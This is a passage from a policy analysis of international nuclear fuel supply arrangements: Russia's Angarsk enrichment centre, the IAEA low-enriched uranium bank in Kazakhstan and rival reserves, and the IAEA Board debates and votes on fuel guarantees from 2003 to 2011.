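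It is less clear whether members had to give up enrichment at home. Russia describes the centre as "oriented chiefly to States not developing uranium enrichment capabilities on their territory", but Loukianova reports that the company's charter requires participants to forgo domestic enrichment. Many governments disliked such conditions. Yudin (2010), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, found broad agreement among states that a shared fuel arrangement did not need a condition of this kind. Russia later insisted on membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which seems to have ended an earlier offer to India.

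Putin's proposal put the centres under IAEA "control", but the National Academies note that the Russian word often means monitoring. Russia never suggested that the agency should manage the plant. Russia accepts inspections voluntarily, as Britain does, and it added the Angarsk plant to its list of sites open to them. It wanted the agency to check the uranium entering the plant, the enriched product and the tails, while keeping its centrifuges secret.

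The talks with the IAEA went slowly, and in late 2008 it was still unclear who would pay for the inspections. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* described the facility as under safeguards by 2012. The World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* mentions safeguards only for the fuel reserve stored at the site. Safeguards at Angarsk serve mainly to show members that their uranium stays in civilian hands.

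### What a share in the centre is worth

Kazakhstan took 10% of the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk as co-founder. Ukraine paid 2.6 million roubles for another 10% in October 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Armenia paid the same amount, then worth about $77,500, for 10% in 2012, which left Russia with 70%.

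At that price the whole company was worth less than $800,000, too little to buy even a tiny enrichment plant. The centre has no plant and arranges for Russian state plants to do the enrichment. Russia installed no new centrifuges for it. Even the Angarsk plant next door may have done little of this work. According to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* (2025), that plant switched in December 2014 to extracting more uranium-235 from old tails, and was not due to resume enriching fresh uranium until 2024. Buying a share in the centre is therefore more like paying a membership fee than owning part of a plant.

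Russia had hoped to sell 49% of the company but never found a buyer for 19%. Uzbekistan declined in 2007, and a government source told the news agency Interfax that the country had "its own vision of the matter". Mongolia expressed interest. Russia also discussed membership with Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Belgium, Finland and others, but none of them had agreed by late 2008. Russia had first devised the idea for Iran, which never seems to have seriously considered joining.

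### Whether any member gave up a plant

Armenia had one power reactor and no use for an enrichment plant. Ukraine and Kazakhstan are harder cases.

Ukraine had a large nuclear industry that relied on Russian fuel, and Loukianova reports that it had considered enriching uranium itself. By 2012 it had ruled this out. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine may set up JV to enrich uranium on Russian territory* reports that the energy minister, Yuriy Boiko, confirmed that Ukraine had committed not to enrich at home. This is the best evidence that the centre changed a member's plans, although Ukraine had only considered a plant.

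Kazakhstan had a stronger commercial reason to enrich, because it was becoming the world's largest uranium producer and wanted to sell more than raw material. Loukianova says there were initial doubts about whether it would agree to forgo enrichment, but it did. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan* describes how it pursued other stages of fuel production at home, studying a conversion plant with the Canadian company Cameco and opening a fuel assembly plant with a Chinese partner in 2021.

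However, besides its tenth of the Angarsk centre, Kazakhstan owned half of a similarly named company, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, which it had set up with Russia in 2006. The partners planned new capacity at Angarsk, starting with 1 million SWU a year in 2011 and reaching 5 million in 2017. They put the plan on hold in 2010 and used an existing plant in the Urals instead, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). Half of a real enrichment business was probably a bigger inducement than the small stake in the international centre.

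In 2020 Kazakhstan's state uranium company, Kazatomprom, sold its half of this second company for about €90 million but kept one share. World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to sell stake in enrichment JV* reports that Kazatomprom gave market conditions as one reason for selling. It kept the share to preserve its contractual access to enrichment. One share served this purpose as well as half the company had, because the access came from the contract.

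Neither country cancelled a plant it had started building. The centre may have made it easier to announce a decision not to enrich and harder to reverse one, but cost and Russia's large existing capacity could have led to the same decision without the centre.

### How Ukraine left without selling its shares

Ukraine used its membership for several years. Before joining, it had paid Russia for enrichment as part of the price of finished fuel. Under a 2012 contract, it would instead send its own natural uranium to the centre for enrichment, and TVEL, Russia's fuel manufacturer, would make the fuel assemblies. World Nuclear News reported that the shareholding would let Ukraine buy enriched uranium at a better price.

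The arrangement survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the war in eastern Ukraine. In 2017 the centre's director, Gleb Yefremov, told Interfax that the founding agreement had just been renewed for ten years. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies* quotes him as saying that the two countries planned to sign a new three-year contract that summer, with the volume set each year according to Ukraine's needs. He attributed the short term to "inexplicable prices" for uranium, not to the conflict.

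Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 ended the relationship. Ukraine's nuclear power company, Energoatom, cut its links with Russian fuel. On 5 February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the Angarsk centre, in which it was a shareholder. The sanctions run until 2073, according to BlackSeaNews' *International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC*.

Energoatom now gets its fuel assemblies from Westinghouse's Swedish subsidiary and the enriched uranium for them from Urenco. World Nuclear News' *Urenco agrees supply deal with Energoatom to 2035* reports that the contract can be extended to 2043. In June 2026 Britain confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee to support these deliveries for the next two years, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026).

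Ukraine seems to have kept its shares in the Angarsk centre after it stopped being a customer. In October 2026 the World Nuclear Association noted that the centre's website still listed Ukraine as a member, alongside Russia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. It is unclear whether Ukraine still has any rights in practice.

The centre still exists, but its foreign members can give it little business. Kazakhstan has no working power reactor and has its own route to Russian enrichment through the other company. That leaves Armenia, which has one reactor. The founding agreement was renewed for ten years in 2017, so it comes up for renewal again in 2027.

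### What a minority owner can do if the host refuses

A minority owner cannot outvote the host. Russia has 70% of the Angarsk centre, and France probably controlled just over half the votes in Eurodif. Even a blocking minority would not help much, because a veto cannot make the company ship fuel. The host government can also hold up a delivery by refusing an export licence, whatever the board decides.

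Going to court is not much more promising. The Eurodif cases were about money and took place in the host's own courts. They produced no fuel for Iran, and more than a decade passed before the final settlement. At Angarsk, Russia promised export rules that would guarantee shipments to members, but a government can change its own rules. The National Academies thought an agreement between governments not to interrupt supply could reassure members. They also warned that a fuel centre would need substantial legal work before a member could enforce its rights against the other shareholders.

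Iran had put more than $1 billion into the French programme and spent years trying to recover it, whereas a member of the Angarsk centre has paid almost nothing for its share and has little to lose financially if the venture fails. But under an arrangement like Ukraine's, the member first sends its own uranium to Russia, which could refuse to enrich it and also keep it.

Russia is not known to have refused supply to a member of the centre. It has restricted fuel exports for political reasons, imposing temporary limits on sales to the United States in November 2024 in response to an American import ban. The United States was not a member, and Reuters called the move symbolic. Ukraine, which was a member, itself refused to deal with Russia. Russia had promised to supply members through any change in international relations, but that promise was of no use to Ukraine once Russia had invaded it.

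Ukraine's reactors kept running because Ukraine had other suppliers. Urenco had worked with Energoatom since 2009, before Ukraine's first delivery from Angarsk, so Ukraine had an existing relationship to build on in 2022. Iran in 1991 was under Western sanctions and could not easily turn to another large supplier. States in that position have the most to gain from a dependable share in a foreign plant, but hosts are also most likely to refuse them.

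## Fuel reserves: the operating record of the IAEA bank and its counterparts

Ukraine could stop buying Russian enrichment because other companies were ready to sell to it. Fuel reserves are meant for countries that have kept their non-proliferation promises but cannot find a willing seller. The IAEA, Russia and the United States each set one up, and Britain offers a written guarantee instead of uranium. No public evidence shows that any of the four has ever fuelled a reactor.

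### From Eisenhower's pool to the three-tier scheme

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Unlike Baruch's plan, the pool could start small without the Soviet Union admitting inspectors or giving up its plants. The powers also could not put the material they gave up into bombs.

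The IAEA began work in 1957, but the pool never became important. The United States preferred to supply its allies directly, under agreements that gave it a say in what they did with the fuel. The agency kept the legal authority to supply nuclear material and, at a member's request, to "act as an intermediary" when one country supplies another. Britain later cited the intermediary power in a proposal that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). Inspection, which Eisenhower had wanted to put off, became the agency's best-known job.

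Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, returned to the idea of international supply in 2003. In June 2007 he presented the agency's Board of Governors with a scheme that had three levels:

1. the existing world market;
2. backup commitments from enrichment companies, with promises from their governments to allow the exports;
3. a reserve of LEU under IAEA control, either a physical stock or a "virtual" one consisting of governments' promises to provide LEU.

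A country could use the second level only after a political interruption of its supply, and the third only if the second had also failed.

For the second level, the World Nuclear Association had already proposed a standard backup clause in enrichment contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service. If politics stopped one supplier from delivering, the others would provide the missing enrichment in equal shares, so that no single company carried the whole burden. The clause remained a proposal. Governments put most of their effort into physical reserves, which have the advantage of already existing when a crisis begins.

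### How the IAEA bank got its uranium

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million in September 2006 to start a fuel bank. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, who advised the organisation, according to Arms Control Today (2015). Within two years, IAEA member states had to contribute another $100 million, or low-enriched uranium of the same value, and the agency's Board had to approve the bank.

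The United States gave $49.5 million, the European Union pledged up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and Norway $5 million. Kuwait completed the sum with $10 million in March 2009. Approval took longer because some developing countries suspected the bank was a step towards restricting their right to enrich. The Nuclear Threat Initiative extended its deadline three times before the Board approved the bank in December 2010, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

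Kazakhstan was the only country to show interest in hosting the IAEA bank. The IAEA took up a formal Kazakh offer in July 2011, but the two sides needed four years to agree on terms. Under the host agreement of August 2015, the IAEA owns the uranium and the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk (Oskemen) stores it, subject to Kazakh safety and security law. The plant had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. The storage building opened in 2017.

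The IAEA bought the uranium through an open tender in 2018. It kept the prices secret to avoid disturbing the market, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*. France's Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019 and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered 28 in December, bringing the stock to 90 tonnes of LEU. That is enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three of its annual refuellings. It took thirteen years from the first pledge to fill the bank. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the $150 million in donations should cover the bank's costs until 2036.

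Both deliveries depended on Russia. Orano's cylinders travelled by sea from France to Russia and then by rail to Kazakhstan, which took more than four weeks. Kazatomprom had its uranium enriched in Russia. The IAEA had needed a transit agreement with the Russian government in 2015 and then a contract with Tenex, the export arm of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reported the contract in 2018. The agency also has a transit agreement with China, which gives it a second route for getting the uranium out, but a country that applied to the bank would still depend on Russia or China to let its shipment through.

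### What a country must do to get the uranium

Suppose a country has one large reactor, and its supplier's government withdraws the export licence. The country must first try to buy LEU on the market or from another government. If that fails, it can apply to the IAEA, whose director general checks the request against criteria approved by the Board.

The IAEA lists five conditions a country must meet to receive low-enriched uranium (LEU) from its bank. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the LEU supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to obtain LEU by any other means. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material there in its latest annual report, and its Board must have no open safeguards issue about the country.

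The director general decides whether to supply fuel and keeps the Board informed, so governments that have cut off a country's supply cannot use their Board seats to veto its request. They still have some indirect influence, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, thinks this eligibility test is largely objective, since the Board's 35 members could dismiss a false accusation by majority vote. He concedes that a country the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not see the director general as impartial.

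Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought an earlier draft of the bank's criteria gave the director general an impossible task. The draft would have let the bank help only if the disruption had no technical or commercial cause. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), he pointed out that the agency does not know what is in fuel contracts, and that arbitrators can take months or years to decide who broke one. The final criteria avoid part of this problem by referring to "exceptional circumstances", but the director general still has to judge whether the country could have bought LEU elsewhere.

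Goldschmidt's other main criticism still applies. A finding that a country has not diverted *declared* material does not rule out hidden material. A country caught with undeclared uranium could place it under safeguards and still meet this criterion while questions remained about where the uranium came from. He wanted the agency to confirm that it had no sign of undeclared activities, and preferably to require the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The Board adopted neither condition.

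Once the director general has approved the request, the country signs a supply agreement and pays in advance. The price is the full cost of restocking the bank, so a country cut off during a shortage would pay the high price that the shortage had caused. At about $86 a pound for uranium and $200 per SWU, close to recent market prices, replacing all 90 tonnes would cost roughly $350 million if the stock is enriched to nearly 5%. One annual refuelling would cost almost $120 million. Both figures exclude conversion and transport.

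The Ulba plant then sends the cylinders by train to a factory that converts the LEU from uranium hexafluoride to oxide, presses it into pellets and builds fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. Assemblies differ between reactor designs, so a reserve of finished fuel would need many types and cost much more. The bank avoids this expense by storing only uranium, but a country must find its own manufacturer. If its reactor's only fuel supplier is in the country that cut it off, the bank's uranium is of little use.

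A country that receives low-enriched uranium (LEU) from the IAEA bank may use it only to make fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's consent. These restrictions do not apply to the rest of the country's nuclear programme. Under the Board's 2010 plan, members' rights to build fuel-cycle plants "shall remain intact", and a country can draw on the bank while operating its own enrichment plant.

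Russia took the same approach to its reserve, which involves no "explicit or implicit" requirement to give up any rights, in the words of a Russian paper quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Russia had tried to be stricter with its enrichment centre at Angarsk. The 2011 volume edited by Yudin reports that the draft founding agreement excluded countries with enrichment plants, and that Russia removed the exclusion shortly before signing because many governments objected.

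### The Russian, American and British alternatives

The table compares the IAEA bank with the three other arrangements. The details come mainly from the IAEA, Yudin's volume, the Congressional Research Service and the British proposal.

| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply | British guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | 90 tonnes of LEU | 120 tonnes of LEU | About 230 tonnes of LEU, as planned in 2012 | A promise not to block exports |
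| Location | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Russia | South Carolina | None |
| Who approves a release | IAEA director general | IAEA director general | US government | No release; the IAEA confirms that the buyer is eligible |
| Price | Full cost of restocking | Recent average market price | Market price | Price in the buyer's existing contract |
| What could still stop delivery | Refusal of transit by Russia and China | Russian refusal to ship | US export law | The supplier's export rules or international obligations |

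Russia's reserve was the first to open, in December 2010. Rosatom had planned for it to hold two full loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The reserve may be closer in size to the IAEA bank than the tonnages suggest, because Yudin's volume gives the 120 tonnes as uranium hexafluoride, about a third of which is fluorine. Russia pays all the running costs. It had spent only about $1 million on the storage site, but the IAEA valued the uranium at more than $300 million when the reserve opened.

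Under Russia's agreement with the IAEA, the director general can order a delivery without asking the Board or Moscow. Russia must then issue the export licences and bring the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There the IAEA takes ownership and immediately transfers it to the buyer, which limits the agency's liability for an accident. But until the handover the uranium belongs to Russia and is on Russian soil, so the agency could do little if Russia refused to ship it. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice. After a delivery, the two sides need only discuss refilling the reserve, although the IAEA said when the reserve opened that income from sales would pay for new stock.

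This reserve is of little use if Russia cuts off supplies. It would be more useful to a country that Western suppliers had refused to serve, provided the country met the safeguards conditions.

In 2005 the United States set aside 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from surplus weapons material for its reserve, and contractors diluted it to make about 290 tonnes of LEU. They were to sell some to cover their costs and leave about 230 tonnes, enough for roughly six annual refuellings. Westinghouse was to store the LEU in Columbia, South Carolina, at its factory for fuel assemblies, so that it would not have to be shipped across the continent before use. Both American and foreign power companies can apply once they have tried and failed to buy fuel on the market. Foreign buyers must go through an American supplier and meet the conditions of US nuclear export law, which include getting American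 consent before they enrich or reprocess the material. The IAEA has no part in the decision, so the reserve does not protect a country against an American embargo.

Britain's guarantee, which the IAEA Board approved in March 2011, belongs to the second of ElBaradei's three levels. It involves no stockpile and costs almost nothing. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary enrichment contract and attach the text of the export licence. The supplier's government promises not to withdraw the licence as long as the IAEA can confirm that the buyer meets the safeguards conditions. Any supplier country may use the model agreement.

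The promise has large exceptions. The government gives it only "so far as it is able", and may revoke the licence to comply with its international obligations or its published export standards, which it writes and could change. An agreement lasts at most three years, whereas a reactor may run for sixty. The parties must settle disputes by talking unless they choose another procedure. Harvey notes that no court could punish a government for breaking the promise. He expected governments to honour it to avoid embarrassment, because a supplier that refused a buyer the IAEA had cleared would appear to be acting for political reasons.

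John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, doubted that anyone would need such arrangements. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010), he said nobody had explained how governments could deny fuel to a country that was meeting its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. His objection is strongest against the British guarantee, which depends on the supplier's goodwill, and weaker against the bank in Kazakhstan, where the IAEA already owns the uranium that donors paid for. The donors would not have to change their minds about the country, although Russia or China would still have to allow the shipment.

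### When the market split after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused the kind of political break that governments had designed these reserves for. Russia was the world's largest enricher, and many of its customers were in countries that now opposed it. But most of the pressure to end the trade came from the buying countries. The United States passed a law in 2024 banning imports of Russian enriched uranium, with temporary waivers, and governments in eastern Europe looked for other suppliers.

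Russia responded with export restrictions that November, but they did not stop the trade. *Enriched Uranium Fuels Russia's War Machine. But the U.S. Still Imports It* (Gorchakov, 2025) reports that Russia revoked existing licences for exports to the United States and banned shipments until the end of 2025. On 12 February 2025 a ship still delivered 100 tonnes of Russian enriched uranium to Baltimore, about as much as the whole IAEA bank holds.

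OSW (2025), a Polish research centre that studies Russia and its neighbours, attributes the continued deliveries partly to Rosatom's need to protect its reputation as a reliable supplier. Rosatom sells nuclear power stations abroad, and a buyer commits to decades of Russian fuel and services. A government that feared losing its fuel would be less likely to sign. Russia was also using the trade to encourage cooperation with Washington, so its restraint may not last. Even so, commercial interest protected American buyers while the two governments were openly hostile.

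If Russia had stopped selling completely, American power companies could not have turned to the IAEA bank, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state with no comprehensive safeguards agreement and is therefore not eligible. They would have had to apply to the American reserve.

Eastern Europe needed fuel assemblies more urgently than LEU. Several countries ran Soviet-designed VVER reactors on Russian assemblies, and more LEU would not have helped them without a factory that could make assemblies for those reactors. Helmeci and Goldman (2025) report in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance* that Westinghouse began developing VVER fuel in the 1990s. It supplied a Finnish plant between 2001 and 2007 and tested assemblies in a Ukrainian reactor in 2005, but lost customers when Finland and the Czech Republic returned to Russian fuel. The European Union put €2 million into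 a new design in 2015.

Because of that work, an alternative supplier was available when the war came. Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic signed contracts with Westinghouse in 2022, and Slovakia followed in 2023. Slovakia and Hungary also signed with the French company Framatome in 2024. But Framatome could not yet make VVER fuel independently, and Helmeci and Goldman warn that it might have to rely on Russian designs and a joint factory with Rosatom's fuel subsidiary, TVEL. A second manufacturer took decades to prepare, but it gave these countries protection that a store of uranium in Kazakhstan could not.

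The IAEA bank went unused through the first years of the war. In August 2024 the Ulba plant said that nobody had requested any of the bank's uranium since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. No later request is publicly known. The evidence that the Russian and American reserves and the British guarantee also went unused is weaker, because it is only that no use has been reported.

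### Whether an unused bank is a success

An IAEA memo that Horner quotes describes the bank as "designed to be used rarely". Supporters can argue that it might be useful even if it never releases any uranium, just as fire insurance is useful even if the house never burns down. A supplier has less to gain from cutting off a country that can get three years' fuel elsewhere, and a government that knows this may feel less need for its own enrichment plant.

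The record offers little evidence that the bank has prevented supply cut-offs or dissuaded states from building enrichment plants. Long before it opened, the National Academies found that no power reactor had ever shut down for lack of fuel, so the absence of cut-offs since December 2019 cannot be attributed to the bank. No government is known to have cancelled an enrichment plant because the bank existed. One might have done so without announcing it, but most countries without a plant had no plans to build one.

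Buyers after 2022 faced serious risks, but these were mostly high prices, dependence on Russian assemblies and their own governments' decision to stop buying from Russia. The bank doesn't relieve high prices, because it charges the full cost of replacement, or dependence on Russian assemblies, because it holds none. It is also far too small for a general crisis, since it holds enough fuel to load one reactor and the world has about 440. Two countries that lost their supplies at the same time could exhaust it in their first refuelling or two. The second reading, that the bank covers a risk most buyers did not have, therefore fits the evidence better.

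However, an American official told Horner that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out", and three years of fuel is a long time for a country with one reactor. Few countries are at that stage. Belarus and the United Arab Emirates started their first reactors in 2020, too recently to show how newcomers would behave in a crisis. Many newcomers also buy their reactor and its fuel assemblies from Russia as a package, so they too would need a second manufacturer before they could use the bank's uranium.

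The bank has at least been cheap insurance. The donors gave about $150 million for both the uranium and the running costs, and at recent prices the uranium alone would be worth more than twice that. A reserve that holds its value does not need to prevent many crises to be worth keeping. But the bank's low cost does not make it a substitute for an enrichment plant for a government that wants one.

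Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's 90-tonne fuel bank, is planning a separate and much larger reserve under its own control. In November 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said the country aimed to build up enough uranium to supply its planned nuclear power stations for more than 100 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026). Stockpiling is easier for Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, than for most countries, and natural uranium would still need enriching abroad unless the country chose reactors that can run without enrichment.

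## What governments said, how they voted and what they built

Governments had twice failed to settle the debate that led to the fuel reserves. The Baruch Plan had failed by the end of the 1940s, and a second round of talks, from 1975 to 1987, ended without agreement. In the third round, from 2003 to 2011, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted three times on fuel guarantees, and the tallies and speeches show who objected and what reasons they gave. A government's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so it helps to compare them with what it built.

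### Why the talks of 1975 to 1987 produced nothing

Washington had tried to get its allies to share enrichment before these talks began. In 1971 the Nixon administration offered them gaseous diffusion technology if they put new plants under multinational control and let American officials in. According to *Multinational Approaches To Limiting The Spread Of Sensitive Nuclear Fuel Cycle Capabilities* (LaMontagne, 2005), European governments disliked these conditions and resented American secrecy about the newer centrifuges, so they moved faster on their own plants, including Eurodif. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger encouraged American companies to share centrifuges with foreign partners, but the companies did not want to give up their trade secrets.

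In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Glaser lists Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan among the countries then seeking enrichment or reprocessing plants, and France and Germany seemed ready to sell to some of them. The new talks therefore dealt mainly with plutonium. In 1975 the first conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a study of shared facilities. The IAEA spent two years examining regional centres where neighbouring countries could handle their spent fuel together, but nobody built one.

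Governments then looked for a technical solution through the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which began in 1977, lasted three years and eventually included 66 countries. It assessed the possible ways of fuelling reactors and the proliferation risks of each. The participants concluded that technology alone could not prevent proliferation, but they could not agree on shared institutions. They proposed a fuel bank, but nothing came of it. Glaser quotes an observer who wrote in 1980 that only "political negotiation and political agreement" could resolve the main issues.

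In 1980 the IAEA set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply as a forum for such negotiation. The committee discussed the terms on which countries could rely on foreign nuclear materials, equipment and technology, and considered regional centres. It stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on recommendations.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 shows why agreement was difficult. Under the act, the United States promised fuel to countries that accepted strict non-proliferation conditions. The act also required the president to pursue an International Nuclear Fuel Authority. American legislators thought the conditions made exports safe, but foreign customers felt that their supplier was changing its terms. LaMontagne reports that the act raised new doubts about American reliability and may have pushed some countries towards building their own enrichment plants. The US government soon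 lost interest in the proposed fuel authority.

Yudin also blames the talks' failure on Cold War tension and the slowdown in nuclear construction. Few countries needed more enrichment, so governments had little to lose by letting the talks fail. One set of guidelines did survive from this period. The main exporting countries, organised as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, wrote it without the buyers and adopted it in 1978. The guidelines encourage sellers of enrichment technology to propose multinational plants instead of national ones.

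### ElBaradei's proposal and the expert group

The discovery of Iran's enrichment programme and of Khan's network reopened the debate. In September 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei suggested limiting enrichment and reprocessing to international centres. He later described a plan in which governments would first guarantee the supply of fuel, then put all new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control, and finally do the same with existing plants. The last step would have applied to the United States, Russia and France as much as to newcomers.

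In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at a reasonable cost to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The 40 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country without a working full-scale plant. Countries that already had plants would keep them. At the 2005 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for the removal of "undue restrictions" on peaceful nuclear trade. Yudin traces much of the later suspicion of fuel banks to Bush's plan and to American and industry proposals that set the same condition for supplying fuel.

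ElBaradei had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice in June 2004. Its chairman was Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The members came from 26 countries and met over seven months, but they took part in a personal capacity, the IAEA notes, so they could not commit their governments. Their February 2005 report suggested five approaches, which states could introduce gradually:

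1. strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts, fuel leasing and commercial fuel banks;
2. create international supply guarantees, perhaps with the IAEA running a fuel bank;
3. encourage owners to convert existing plants to multinational ones voluntarily;
4. build new plants under joint ownership, especially regional ones;
5. if nuclear power expanded greatly, develop stronger arrangements by region or continent.

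The experts did not recommend making multinational ownership compulsory, which they said "would amount to a change in the scope of Article IV". They also found that "a healthy market" for fuel existed and could largely meet the need for assured supply. Governments therefore had little reason to go beyond the first two approaches, and most proposals over the next few years were for backup guarantees or reserves.

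### What officials told LaMontagne

Stephen LaMontagne, a master's student at Harvard, interviewed officials and experts while the group was at work. He wrote his study for the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. He wanted to know whether a group of suppliers could guarantee fuel to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and whether governments would accept this arrangement.

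He names thirteen interviewees. Eleven worked for American organisations, including three in the US government and two at the enrichment company USEC, and the other two worked for the IAEA. He also spoke to unnamed officials from Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Japan and Russia. Almost all officials from potential supplier countries were interested in the idea, but most interviewees doubted that governments had the political will to work out the details.

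The individual answers are more revealing:

- Brazil supported a multinational group of suppliers but would join only as a supplier, never as a customer.
- Canada had no enrichment plant but wanted to keep the option of building one.
- Japan worried about the effect on its own fuel programme and doubted that the scheme would do much against proliferation.
- France preferred partnerships like Eurodif.
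- Russia was lukewarm and wanted a small trial first.
- Australia was "agnostic" about whether it would work.

Each of these governments sold uranium or fuel services, or had or wanted its own fuel industry. LaMontagne named Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam as countries planning their first reactors, but he interviewed nobody from their governments, so the study provides little evidence of how a typical customer would have answered. He also interviewed only one official, anonymously, from most governments, and his client was the American government.

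One US official's statement proved a poor guide to later policy. Richard Stratford, who directed nuclear energy affairs at the State Department, said the United States would not give uranium to the IAEA without a veto over where it went. Five years later, the United States sponsored the IAEA bank, in which the agency's director general decides who gets the fuel. But it gave the bank money rather than its own uranium, which probably made it easier to accept having no veto.

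Stratford also thought most countries and power companies would pay to have their spent fuel taken away, but few suppliers wanted it. Russia was the only realistic host for an international store, and Stratford expected Congress to object if Russia might extract plutonium from the fuel. Suppliers were offering to guarantee fresh fuel, which customers could already buy, while mostly declining to solve many customers' waste problem.

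In his own proposal, LaMontagne tried to avoid a dispute over Article IV by asking customers to promise not to enrich or reprocess for ten years at a time. He also suggested penalties for countries that stayed out, such as denying them help with reactors, investment in new enrichment plants, or even seats on the IAEA Board. Countries that feared a voluntary scheme would become compulsory could have pointed to these penalties.

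### How the Board voted

About a dozen proposals followed, and several early ones required customers to forgo enrichment. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, had included this condition in 2006 but announced in March 2009 that it would drop it. Its *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains that countries considering their first reactors saw the condition as an attempt by existing sellers to keep a monopoly. It made them more inclined to develop their own technology, in case the sellers later abused their position. This is good evidence because the association's members include the sellers, who had no reason to invent a complaint against themselves.

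In June 2009 the Board discussed the IAEA bank, the Russian reserve and Germany's plan for an enrichment plant under IAEA control. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, refused to endorse any of them. In a statement that Yudin reprints, it rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". It also objected that the reserves would hold no fuel assemblies and that the proposals offered nothing for reactors that run on natural uranium. It added that a government that cut off supplies for political reasons could claim a technical or commercial problem, which would make the state it had cut off ineligible for help.

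The Board normally decides by consensus, but Russia asked for a vote on its reserve that November. Two more votes followed within sixteen months.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2009 | Russian reserve at Angarsk | 23 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 December 2010 | IAEA bank | 28 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 March 2011 | British guarantee | 26 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

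The eight votes against the Russian reserve came from Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. A diplomat told Horner that the countries withholding support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights", although the resolution stated that it would not affect those rights. Some also complained of having too little time to consider the proposal.

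The United States had asked its embassies to seek support for the Russian reserve, as the State Department's *Cablegate* message shows, and it lobbied harder before the 2010 vote on the IAEA bank. Horner's country-by-country table suggests that the eight original opponents shifted less than the result implies. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board by then. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela moved from voting against to abstaining, and Pakistan stayed away to show that it wanted no part in the project. None of the eight voted for the IAEA bank or, three months later, for the British guarantee.

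Support rose by five votes. India and Kenya switched from abstaining to voting in favour, and Azerbaijan, which had supported the Russian plan but missed the first vote, was present this time. The other two votes came from changes in the Board's membership. Ownership also differed, with Russia owning the first reserve and the IAEA due to own the second, so the tallies cannot show how much the lobbying achieved.

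India voted for the bank but explained that it wanted to take part "as a supplier state". It could not have drawn on the bank in any case, because it does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. An American official told Horner that some countries supported the bank as insurance, whereas the United States cared mainly about non-proliferation.

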